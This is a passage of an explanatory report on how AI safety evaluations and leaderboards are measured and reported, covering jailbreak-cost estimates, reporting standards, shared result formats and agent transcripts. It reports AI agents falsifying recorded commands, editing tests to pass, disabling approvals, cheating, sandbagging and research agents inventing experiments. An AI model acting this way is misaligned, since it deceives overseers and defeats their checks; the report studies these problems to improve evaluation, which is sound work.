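The counts are measured. FAR.AI calculated the two lower costs by dividing its spending on the random search by the number of jailbreaks found. This implies that it spent about $3,700 on Grok, at $58 per jailbreak, and about $5,000 on Gemini, at $278 per jailbreak.

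The $58 figure needs few assumptions as a record of what FAR.AI paid per jailbreak, but it is only an estimate of what an attacker would pay. An attacker would need FAR.AI's tools to match that price, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges. An attacker also needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be variations on one idea.

The technical report therefore includes another calculation, for an attacker who tries combinations in random order and stops at the first success. The attacker gives each one eight attempts and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Otherwise the attacker continues to 103 attempts, enough to be fairly sure that it meets the 75% mark. In simplified notation,

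cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (N / W) × d,

where *c* is the average cost of an attempt, *s* the share of combinations that pass the eight-attempt screen, *N* the number of combinations and *W* the number expected to pass both stages. The last term, *d*, is at least 1 and raises the cost when the successes are near-copies of each other.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of 1,000 combinations pass the screen, 50 should pass both stages and *d* is 1.5. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per combination and tries 20 combinations on average. Those 350 attempts cost $17.50, or about $26 after the correction.

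By this calculation, an attack on Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206 and an attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $307 to $581, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model.

The choice of calculation can reverse the order of the domains by cost. In its announcement, FAR.AI calls cyber Grok's weakest domain, at $24. The calculation for a single attacker puts cyber at $206, the highest of the four domains where attacks on Grok worked. The correction for near-copies may be the reason.

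FAR.AI's announcement also overstates what $58 buys. It describes an attack that worked "across every domain we tested", but FAR.AI's technical report bases the same figure on attacks that worked in at least one domain. None of those attacks worked on Grok 4.5 in biology.

### What the $14,000 floor means

If no attack works, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues replace the zero with 3, by the same reasoning that puts an upper limit of about 1% on the rate of harmful answers when 300 prompts produce none. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that work is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 combinations on average.

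The technical report states this as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 if a universal jailbreak exists. That is too strong, because the calculation gives an average and some attackers would spend less. If exactly 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would have about a one-in-four chance of finding one in the first 100, for less than a third of that amount.

The $14,200 figure is also hard to derive from the formula. It is the same for all 12 pairs of model and domain in which FAR.AI found nothing, including Grok and Gemini in biology, although attempts on four companies' models are unlikely to cost the same. It also stays the same for an attacker who skips the eight-attempt screen, whereas skipping the screen raises the median cost for Gemini across domains from $393 to $3,300.

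This suggests that the floor includes the full 103 attempts for every combination. Against a well-protected model, nearly every combination would fail the screen, so a sensible attacker would stop after eight attempts. If nothing else in the calculation changed, the floor would fall to roughly $1,100.

The gap between the models depends heavily on such choices. In the headline figures, the two strongest models cost at least 245 times as much to break as Grok 4.5. With the median cost for a single attacker, the ratio is 87, and without the screen it is 15. Grok was the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest under every set of assumptions FAR.AI tried.

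The ranking does not depend on the dollar figures. Hundreds of attempts succeeded against two models and none against the other two, which is strong evidence of a difference.

The zeros cover only the fixed combinations of attacks that FAR.AI tested. It left out methods that adapt an attack to the model's replies, and those might succeed where the fixed combinations failed. Its automated graders also missed 23.6% of the successes that people confirmed. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69%, which is below the 75% mark, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The miss rate for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is unknown, because the human check of 200 answers from their earlier models found no successes.

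### Illustrative figures and placeholders

An illustrative figure is harmless if it is clearly labelled. Li and colleagues, for example, used pass marks of 0.5 and 0.7 to show how a change of settings could turn a pass into a fail. They call the marks illustrative and say they chose them after seeing the results, so nobody has a reason to cite 0.7 as the standard for a safe model.

Illustrative scores are easier to mistake for test results when they use real models' names. The Inspect Evals guide includes illustrative scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5, which would look like real results if someone copied them without the surrounding text.

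Placeholders can also end up in a published leaderboard. The page text of McGill NLP's *SafeArena Leaderboard* lists one Llama model twice, with safety scores of 55.0 and 34.0. The row with 55.0 combines Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score and refusal rate with GPT-4o's rate of harmful completions. Each entry in that row is the longest in its column, or the first of the longest if several tie, so the row is probably a hidden one that the software uses to set column widths. People looking at the page may never see it, but a program that reads the text could report that Llama ties with Claude for first place, when its real score of 34.0 puts it third of five.

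A hasty reader or a program could also mistake targets for results. *Model Evaluation for Responsible AI* (Naik, 2026) describes a dashboard that tests six models every week. The page text has "No evaluation data yet" in place of the leaderboard, perhaps because the results load separately. The percentages beside the metrics, such as an attack success rate below 5%, are targets.

There appears to be no documented case of someone citing an illustrative number as a safety result, so the risk is hypothetical, though plausible. People copy numbers more often than captions, and a program that extracts text may not distinguish the visible parts of a page from the hidden ones. Anyone who checked the original would probably notice the mistake, but many readers of a copied table will not check it.

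### Wrong numbers in AI-written research

Researchers have measured a related problem, invented results, in papers written by AI. The papers present these results as the outcomes of tests, so the results are not illustrative figures.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied 135 papers by nine AI research agents, of which an AI judge had passed only 21 for integrity. They checked by hand 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from another experiment, metric or run, and invented numbers were less common.

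Checking a copied figure by searching for it in the source can miss a misattribution. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that such a search would accept between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers in their study. In the Future of Life Institute's HELM Safety sheet, for example, seven of the 36 scores are 0.97, including Claude Sonnet 4.5's average and Grok 4's XSTest score. If someone wrote that Grok 4 averaged 0.97, a search would find the number, although Grok 4's average is 0.84.

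A better check covers the words around a number as well as its value. The researchers built one, and 78 of the 85 claims that passed it were traceable to the right source. Only about a quarter of all claims passed, however, and most of those that failed were traceable too. A failed check is therefore a reason to look again, not evidence that the number is wrong.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) found AI-written papers that described experiments nobody had run, although the agent had been told not to invent any. The invented experiments tended to appear in secondary analyses, where reviewers are less likely to notice them.

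Checking numbers against the data while writing a paper seems to reduce fabrication. In a small trial, *Paper Pilot* (2026) reduced the share of fabricated numbers from 21% to 5% with one model and from 13% to 4% with another. The trial used invented data tables, which the paper calls synthetic and illustrative. None of these studies examined safety leaderboards, so their rates should not be applied to leaderboard figures.

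### The GPT-5 deception chart

A measured figure can also be wrong because of how it is presented. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chart of how often its models behaved deceptively printed the wrong number for GPT-5 on coding tasks. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reported that the corrected rate was 16.5% and that this matched the height of the original bar. OpenAI also corrected a misdrawn bar in a separate chart of programming scores.

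Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed tired staff who had been working late. This is believable because a wrong number above a correctly drawn bar looks like a typing error.

Labelling the figure "Measured by OpenAI, August 2025" would not have prevented this error, because the label would have accurately described the test even though the number was wrong. Generating the chart's bars and numbers from one published data file would have been a better safeguard. Viewers of the chart could at least notice that the bar and the number disagreed, whereas readers of a table would have had nothing to compare the number with.

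### The table with its labels restored

The easiest way to repair the table of companies is to give each figure its own row. All the real figures in the table are copied, so the status column shows the status each one had in its source.

| System | Measure | Figure | Status at source | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | HarmBench score | 0.98 | measured | HELM Safety, via Future of Life Institute | released October 2, 2025; copied November 3 |
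| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HarmBench score | 0.92 | measured | same | same |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HarmBench score | 0.65 | measured | same | same |
| Grok 4 | HarmBench score | 0.40 | measured | same | same |
| GLM-4.6 | HarmBench score | none | not evaluated | same | same |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | cost of a universal jailbreak | more than $14,200 | estimated floor, none found | Timm and colleagues | tested in the week of July 13, 2026 |
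| Claude Fable 5 | cost of a universal jailbreak | more than $14,200 | estimated floor, none found | same | same |
| Grok 4.5 | cost of a universal jailbreak | $58 | estimated from 63 found | same | same |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | cost of a universal jailbreak | $278 | estimated from 18 found | same | tested in the week of June 29, 2026 |
| Z.ai's models | cost of a universal jailbreak | none | not tested | same | not applicable |
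| Example Corp | HarmBench score | 0.75 | illustrative | invented | no test |
| Example Corp | cost of a universal jailbreak | $5,000 | illustrative | invented | no test |

No real model has both a score and a cost. The row for xAI had combined a 2025 score with the cost of attacking a model that FAR.AI tested nine months later, and Grok 4.5 might score above or below 0.40 on HarmBench.

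## What reporting standards ask for and what developers disclose

A label such as "measured by HELM Safety" identifies the source of a score, but anyone re-running the test also needs its configuration. Several groups have proposed lists of what a test report should contain. The lists were written for different purposes, and each omits something that can change a safety score.

### The proposed standards

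In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) present a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests of AI models, which they drew up after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test addresses, the items and grading, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the results, a comparison point such as human experts, and the conclusions. STREAM assesses only the report, so a report that fully described a weak test would do well.

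In May 2026, OpenAI published a list of what outside evaluators of frontier models should report. The list covers the kind of claim they are testing, the system they are testing it on, the budget they used, and how they checked for problems such as cheating, leaked test items and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model.

In *SafetyRepro*, Li and colleagues propose the GRID card, which records the settings used to produce one model's score on one benchmark. The card also reports how much the score, pass-or-fail verdict and ranking change under other settings.

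Gertler and colleagues turned their eight-part description of the harness into a specification with 15 mandatory fields. Twelve describe a release of the harness, and the other three record a single run's starting configuration, any important changes during the run, and its final state. Run records matter because some agents can edit their own tools and settings, and a description of the harness at release would not show those changes. For example, an agent might edit a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then give a new tool write access, and finally switch off the approval that the tool needed.

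HarnessCard is a lighter alternative. *Harness Engineering for Language Agents* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into control (instructions, tests and permissions), agency (the actions open to the model) and runtime (memory, retries and budgets). According to Gertler and colleagues, HarnessCard describes the harness once, at publication, and puts permissions and sandboxing in one field. Combining them loses information because these controls can fail separately. An agent that stays inside its sandbox, the isolated area where it may act, can still delete files there without permission.

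*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that the harness should be reported because, on long tasks, it often affects performance more than the choice between models of comparable ability does.

The newest guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. It builds on a US draft for voluntary use, which NIST opened for public comment in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

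The table shows what each standard includes in its own list of fields or recommendations. HarnessCard is omitted because it covers mostly the same material as the harness specification, in less detail.

| Field | STREAM | OpenAI's list | GRID card | Harness specification | NAAIMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | exact version | model and reasoning setting | hash (digital fingerprint) of the weights | identifier and version | version and provider |
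| System prompt | not named | only as part of the harness | only as something not varied | sources of instructions; text may stay private | prompt templates |
| Harness version | not named | harness, but no version | settings, but no version | exact version and release date | exact version of the code |
| Budget | number of runs | turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost | not named | time and resource limits | reasoning effort and number of trials |
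| Judge | model, process and comparison with other graders | scoring method, for comparisons between models | scoring rule | not named | scoring settings, judge logs and a check against people |
| Sample size | number of items | not named | only whether the items varied | not named | advice on choosing it |
| Uncertainty | required | not named | range across settings | not named | standard errors or intervals |

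STREAM also requires developers to describe their "elicitation techniques". The term could cover the system prompt and harness, but a developer that reads it less carefully could leave them out and still believe it had complied.

OpenAI's list is the most thorough on budgets, but it omits the number of test items and the margin of error. An evaluator could follow the whole list and readers still couldn't tell whether a two-point lead was due to chance.

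STREAM and the harness specification together would cover every row. But the current version of STREAM applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks, although McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly simple to extend to areas such as cybersecurity.

The governments' shared NAAIMES guidance has a bigger gap, because it currently does not officially cover most of what safety leaderboards measure. It excludes tests of safeguards (even automated refusal tests), tests of agents, and tests of how models tend to behave. Of the six tests in the CAIS Risk Index, probably only the miscalibration score falls clearly within its scope. Much of the advice would still be useful for the other five, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network will turn to agents next.

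### Three model reports checked against STREAM

Developers usually describe their safety tests in a model report, also called a model card or system card. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (October 2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM reporting standard. All three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed.

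For most tests, two of the three researchers separately rated each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, sometimes by majority vote, and invited the companies' safety teams to object. The procedure was careful, although all three had helped write STREAM. They deliberately chose developers that disclosed a lot, so the average model report of the time was probably worse.

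Of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report fully satisfied eight and at least one partly satisfied another eight. None of the reports met the remaining seven. (STREAM's total of 28 includes alternatives, such as separate questions for human and automated graders, which probably explains the lower number.)

Results for individual tests were worse than this combined result. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. The companies also omitted different information. For the Virology Capabilities Test, Google gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human expert scores but no confidence intervals.

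None of the reports included an example question, a full account of how the testers elicited the model's abilities, or a description of a specific result that would have disproved the developer's conclusions. The missing elicitation details are the most serious obstacle to re-running the tests. The lack of example questions is a bigger problem for validity, because readers can't judge what a test measures without seeing one.

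The o3 report shows how much a test's format can matter. The Virology Capabilities Test has an easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer, and a harder one, in which it has to find them all. OpenAI used the easier version, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When the test's developer, SecureBio, ran the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone reading only OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. OpenAI did disclose the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder version only later, but the report should have explained how the format might hide an improvement.

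Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, which makes the results look much more worrying. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison on the virology test is unfair, however, because the experts took a harder version than Gemini did.

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions asked for isolated facts or for a plan. Anthropic did disclose the number of questions, which lets readers calculate that a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points.

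### Disclosure in 2026

There appears to be no similar study of the system cards that developers published in 2026. A much larger study, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covers public test results of all kinds. It collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the minimum information needed to re-run the test. For an ordinary test, that meant only the temperature and the maximum answer length, while agent tests also required the harness, the evaluation plan and its limits.

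Even by this low standard, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one field. Every agent test lacked the plan and the limits. Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outside evaluator both reported results for the same model and benchmark. The outside evaluators filled in 16.6% of the basic fields, and the developers filled in 0.0%.

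A figure of exactly zero may partly reflect how the database collects results. It draws on evaluation software, copied leaderboards and volunteer contributions, any of which could miss a setting that a developer mentions only in the text of a long report. The finding is therefore better evidence of what a reader can easily look up than of what developers have disclosed.

The missing settings matter because evaluators often disagree. When several organisations reported the same metric for the same model, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since Reuel and colleagues applied the same threshold whatever the sample size, but nobody can tell which ones without the settings. Safety benchmarks do better than agent benchmarks in one respect, because developers were the only source for 0.8% of safety results,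 compared with 15.1% of agent results.

Even a company with a good list of what to report may not follow it. In May, OpenAI asked outside evaluators to report the harness and the number of attempts, but its own two accounts of the experiments that followed the Hugging Face incident later named different harnesses and left out the number of runs.

### What laws and commitments require

Gertler and colleagues looked at laws in the European Union, California, Colorado and South Korea and found that none prescribes a common record of the harness. All of them require some documentation or disclosure, but they apply to different systems and companies.

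The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a rule on reproducibility. As NAAIMES notes, an appendix to its safety chapter requires signatories' model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (meaning that the results hold outside the test) and reproducibility. The appendix doesn't specify which details developers must report to meet this requirement. A developer could meet it with records that only a regulator sees, which would give a leaderboard's readers no new information.

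The EU's AI Act sets more specific requirements, but for different systems, those it classes as high-risk. It requires technical documentation of how a system's components fit together, how the developer tested it and which changes the developer planned in advance. It also requires automatic logs. These duties could produce much of the information in a harness record. However, an amendment has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

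California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026 (*Silent Revision*, 2026). The legislature found that not all developers provided "reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (*OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026) and said that reporting needed to be mandatory and standardized. The law makes some reporting mandatory but does not standardize how developers describe their harnesses, so two developers could both comply and still publish results that nobody can compare.

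Colorado's law requires documentation for automated technology that materially influences important decisions about people. South Korea's law has transparency provisions for the systems it covers, but neither law is aimed at benchmark scores.

Outside auditors may soon see more than the public does. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, a month after the hiring deadline. It is unclear whether the standards will cover how to record a test, since a company can have good internal controls and still publish a score without the test settings.

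How useful these audits are to outsiders will depend on what the auditors can publish. METR's Frontier Risk Report is an encouraging precedent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared nonpublic information for it and did not require METR to get their approval before publishing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends making this standard practice. Developers would have a narrow right to remove sensitive details, and evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any removal affected their conclusions.

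### Security and commercial secrecy

The most serious objection to fuller reports is that publishing dangerous questions or working jailbreaks could help attackers. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, proposes giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public would get a description of the method and of how the evaluators built and checked the dataset, perhaps with invented examples. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more. The developer would get the full findings, including any weaknesses it needs to fix. STREAM has a similar arrangement, in which a developer shows the sensitive details to an independent body and publishes that body's statement about them.

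These are good answers. The objection also applies only to test items and attack methods, and hardly to the rows in the table above. Publishing that a test had 300 items, used a particular judge and had a margin of error of 3 points would not help anyone build a weapon. OpenAI qualifies its whole list with "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", which is much broader than necessary.

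Commercial secrecy is a more plausible reason to withhold the harness and system prompt, because companies invest in these and rivals could copy them. Gertler and colleagues reply that a public record need not include source code or private prompts. A developer could publish a hash of each file, which changes if the file changes, and keep the files themselves for authorised inspectors. They cite the software industry's "bill of materials", a structured list of a program's components, as evidence that partial disclosure can be useful. A second team could use a hash to confirm that it had the right prompt, but it would still need the company's help to get the prompt and re-run the evaluation. Some companies may be overestimating the harm from disclosure, since xAI already publishes the system prompts of its consumer products.

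### The cost of reporting

Longer reports take more time to prepare and review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that this could make developers less willing to take part in voluntary assessments. The extra time is also a problem for small evaluators, and NAAIMES does not specify which of its recommendations they should prioritize.

Some reporting fields take much more work to fill in than others. Anyone who has run a test already knows the model version, the number of items and the token limit, and can report them in a few lines. Reed and colleagues found that developers could fill some gaps just by summarising the benchmark's original paper. Comparing a judge with human graders or repeating the test under many settings takes far more work. Standards could reasonably require the easy fields from everyone and the harder ones only when a score supports an important claim.

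Software can also produce much of the documentation. Reuel and colleagues note that people have rarely adopted documentation they have to fill in by hand, so their system draws on existing records. Gertler and colleagues recommend generating the harness description from the configuration, because a separate document soon goes out of date.

An automatic record can still be wrong, particularly when an agent has access to it. Gertler and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which METR found that agents had shared ways to make the recorded commands differ from the ones they ran. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small falsified passages of this kind. Gertler and colleagues therefore want the record kept where the agent can't change it and compared with independent observations.

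### When a complete form is still misleading

A developer can fill in every field truthfully and still mislead readers by choosing the settings that give the best result. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a company can game their own GRID card by choosing which group of settings to report. They call the card a starting point that regulators could not yet rely on.

Their data show how this could work. One field on the card gives the share of pairs of configurations that disagree about whether a model passes. If a share *p* of *n* configurations pass, this share is

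2n/(n − 1) × p(1 − p).

The disagreement rate is the share of configuration pairs that give opposite verdicts, and with 48 configurations it can't exceed about 51%. Qwen2.5-7B had a rate of 49.6% on BBQ, the test of social bias, with an illustrative pass mark of 0.7. The model therefore passed in either 20 or 28 of the 48 configurations, so the verdict depended almost entirely on the settings. But a company promoting Qwen could declare a smaller group containing only configurations in which the model passed. The card would then show a disagreement rate of zero without containing any incorrect numbers.

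Li and colleagues suggest that someone other than the company making the claim should control the card when it is for official use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) similarly argues for third-party audits and checks by the platforms that host models, because developers have an incentive to disclose selectively.

Another remedy is preregistration, which means fixing the settings and publishing the plan before anyone sees the results. STREAM asks whether developers preregistered the conditions that would prove their conclusions wrong, and NAAIMES describes preregistration as best practice. Hardly anyone seems to do it. In Reuel and colleagues' database, the field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

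Preregistration doesn't suit every test, since evaluators often need to adjust prompts to find out what a model can do. For these cases, NAAIMES advises them to record the settings they tried and discarded, and to make adjustments on different items from those used for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for adjustment and 20% to 30% for the final test. This prevents evaluators from tuning the settings to the final questions, but it also makes the published score less precise. A 300-item benchmark would have only 60 to 90 items left for the final test, and the margin of error for a score near 50% would rise from about 6 points to between 10 and 13. A leaderboard that compares models with similar scores would need a larger final set.

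Stricter reporting rules may not help much. ISED warns that overly rigid rules can encourage gaming, presumably because evaluators start trying to satisfy the form. It also recommends disclosing the evaluator's relationship with the developer, which is missing from the table above. This would show readers which evaluators had a reason to choose favourable settings, though not whether they did.

Gertler and colleagues expect that, without a legal requirement, the pressure for better records will come mainly from large customers and from leaderboards that refuse entries lacking such records. Leaderboard operators that run their own tests, such as CAIS, don't need to wait for developers, because they already know or can calculate their harness, budget, judge, number of items and margin of error. They depend on the developer mainly for the exact model version and any hidden prompts and filters,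 and can write "not disclosed" if the developer won't provide these details.

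## Making results checkable: records, re-runs and private tests

Even with a complete test report, an outsider can't check the score without the model's saved answers or a way to produce new ones.

### Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever is a common format for test results and a public database that uses it. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits, launched it in February 2026. In September, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) presented the coalition's work with UK AISI. AISI's Inspect software writes a log for every task it evaluates (UK AISI, *Log Files*), and the coalition can turn these logs into shared records.

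A converter copies the details of a log into fixed fields. It produces one file for the run and, if the log includes individual answers, a second file with one line per answer. A validation program then checks that the required fields are present and have permitted values. It checks only the form of the record, so it won't catch an incorrect score that is entered in the proper format. The coalition has converters for Inspect, HELM and lm-evaluation-harness.

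A record covers who ran the test and whether they work for the developer, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores, including their range and whether higher is better. Stating the direction would have settled whether 100 on the Risk Index's virology test is the best possible score or the worst.

One record in EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* gives Grok 2's accuracy on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. The record lists Arcadia Impact as a third-party evaluator and Inspect 0.3.87 as the software. Arcadia Impact created Inspect Evals with AISI and the Vector Institute, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025). The score is 0.03846..., which a reader can recognize as 1/26 only because it wasn't rounded to 4%. The hardest of GAIA's three levels has 26 public questions, so Grok 2 was probably tested only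 on those and answered one correctly.

Contributors can leave fields blank, and they often do. On average across the 31 source formats, weighted equally, 23% of results include the temperature and 30% include the number of samples. A stricter database would have better records but far fewer of them. The coalition's choice to allow blank fields seems right for a collection of existing results, as long as nobody treats inclusion in the database as a sign of quality. When two results conflict, as LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores did, the database keeps both. Contributors can correct or retract a record, but they can't quietly overwrite it.

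The coalition can also send scores to model pages on Hugging Face, with a link back to the full record. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes badges that distinguish between scores from the model's author, scores from other people and independently verified scores. Readers could confuse the badge for verified scores with the checkmark on the coalition's own site, which shows only that a result came from an organisation's official account. A model's author can hide other people's results from the model's page, though the records stay in the database. The converter handles four benchmarks so far, all capability tests, so it does not yet help readers of safety leaderboards.

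### A re-run of HELM

In June 2026, the coalition reported its own re-run in the paper *Every Eval Ever*. It ran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks, converted HELM's official results and its own to the shared format, and compared the scores item by item. IBM Research wrote in *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* that the results "aligned nicely" overall. IBM helps lead the project, so its assessment is not neutral, but *Every Eval Ever* also gives details of the mismatches.

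On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, about 92% of the item scores matched, and the researchers attribute the mismatches to randomness in the models' answers. On a reasoning test, HELM's saved answers from a model called Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the new answers contained text and scored low but above zero. Someone who saw only HELM's average would probably have concluded that Pythia was bad at reasoning, when HELM had no answers from it to grade. The mismatch in examples mentioned earlier arose on a third test because a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows from which HELM picks examples.

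The shared format exposed these differences, but researchers may not be able to find out why two answers differ if a record lacks details of how the model ran.

Re-running everything would also be expensive. IBM Research estimates that reproducing the database's results would cost up to $370,000, excluding agent tests, reasoning models and repeated runs. For most scores, the saved answers are therefore the only evidence outsiders are likely to examine.

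### Scores for every item

Stanford AIMS Lab publishes HELM Safety's results on XSTest as a grid of 81 models and 450 prompts. Each of the 36,450 cells contains a 1 if the model responded correctly and a 0 if it did not. A reader can recompute any model's score from its row and calculate statistics that HELM did not report.

A model that is annoying and one that is dangerous can have the same average score. Suppose a model gets 405 of the 450 prompts right, for a score of 0.90. If all 45 errors are on the 250 harmless prompts, the model refuses 18% of those and never helps with a harmful request. If all 45 are on the 200 harmful prompts, it answers 22.5% of those and never refuses a harmless one.

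The grid has a result for every model on every prompt, so readers can compare any two models and count the prompts that only one of them fails. As the earlier paired comparisons showed, whether a small lead is meaningful can depend on that count.

Item scores also help people find grading errors. Stanford AIMS Lab fits a Rasch model to the grid. This is the formula that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, but with a discrimination of 1 for every prompt. Under this formula, an AI model with an ability of 2 has a 98% chance of responding correctly to a prompt with a difficulty of −2. If the grid has a 0 there, either the AI model did something unusual or the judge made a mistake, and a person should read the answer. If the best models fail on a prompt and the worst succeed, the prompt itself is probably faulty.

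The lab fitted the formula to 80% of the cells and tested it on the rest. Given one correct and one incorrect response from the held-out cells, the formula gave a higher chance to the correct one about 90% of the time. That is accurate enough to make a useful list of answers to check, but not to correct scores automatically.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that every evaluation should come with item-level data. Its archive, OpenEval, has 10 million responses to 155,000 items, and the paper uses the responses to identify low-quality items. To re-score a test with a new judge, however, a researcher needs the text of the answers, not only a zero or one for each item.

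Item data can also make re-runs cheaper. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten items, each chosen based on the previous answers, could stand in for several full safety benchmarks and cut the cost by 97% to 99%. A team could test a model this way each month and run the full benchmark only if the result changed. The items would have to vary, since a developer could easily train a model to pass a fixed set of ten.

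### Logs from agent tests

An agent's score can leave out much more than a refusal score can, because each run involves many actions. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts, which found refusals by the model and faults in its tools. On a test of dangerous abilities, both make a model look safer than it is. For example, a model that refuses a hacking task gets the same zero as one that can't do it.

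In *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, a tool found that the test environment for InterCode, a hacking benchmark, lacked software packages that the agent had tried to use. Adding them raised the success rate of GPT-4o, now an old model, from 68.6% to 78%. Transcripts can also reveal scores that are too high. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation uses them to find and fix cases of cheating, as it explains in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

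Transcripts have become too long for people to read. UK AISI's *Transect* (2026) announced a tool that turns a transcript into an interactive timeline. Some of the tool's scanners extract recorded facts, such as the number of tokens used at each step. Others use AI judges to label what the agent was doing, and each label links to the passage it is based on.

Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, tried it on a run in which a Claude Opus 4.7 agent had to write a machine-learning paper. The agent made 554 tool calls and set up 79 sub-agents, which generated 89% of the run's 13 million tokens. The timeline showed that the agents spent most of their effort on operations and writing, with little sign of a sustained period of forming hypotheses. A reader of the finished paper could easily have missed this.

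AI judges introduce a new reproducibility problem because analysts have to choose the judge, its instructions and the unit it labels, and different reasonable choices could lead to different findings. Pilditch and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to keep the transcripts, the rule for selecting runs, the judge's settings, any custom code and the stored labels. Outsiders can then inspect the original labels without re-running the judge, which might produce different ones. Agreement between judges doesn't show that a label is right. For instance, one scanner classifies sub-agents by the instructions they received, but a sub-agent may have done something else.

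### One checkable entry

The entry below is invented. It shows what an operator could publish beside a single attack success rate, and what would happen to each part if the provider later withdrew the model.

| Part | Example | If the provider withdraws a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | dated snapshot, developer's endpoint, default reasoning effort | nobody outside can query it |
| Items | 300 requests, version 2.1, with a hash of the file | still usable |
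| Software | Inspect version and the exact commit (saved state) of the test code | still usable |
| Container | digest of the image | still usable |
| Seed | 7, for choosing and ordering the items | still selects the same items, but they get no new answers |
| Logs | all prompts, answers and scores from five runs | become the only evidence of what the model did |
| Judge | open-weight model, with a hash of its weights, its instructions and its threshold | still usable on the saved answers |
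| Re-run | second team, five runs, tolerance agreed in advance | impossible unless it has already happened |

A container image is a packaged copy of the operating system, libraries and files that a program needs. A second team can check the image's digest, which is a hash, to confirm that it has the identical package. Ghaderi (2026) found in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* that none of eight well-known agent benchmark papers fully disclosed such an image. One person scored the papers in a single pass, but a finding of zero out of eight is unlikely to depend much on borderline cases.

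If the judge is a closed model, its provider may withdraw it as well, and nobody could then grade the saved answers the same way again. An operator can archive an open-weight judge instead. It may be slightly less accurate, but the operator can measure the difference by comparing both judges' grades with human labels on a sample of answers.

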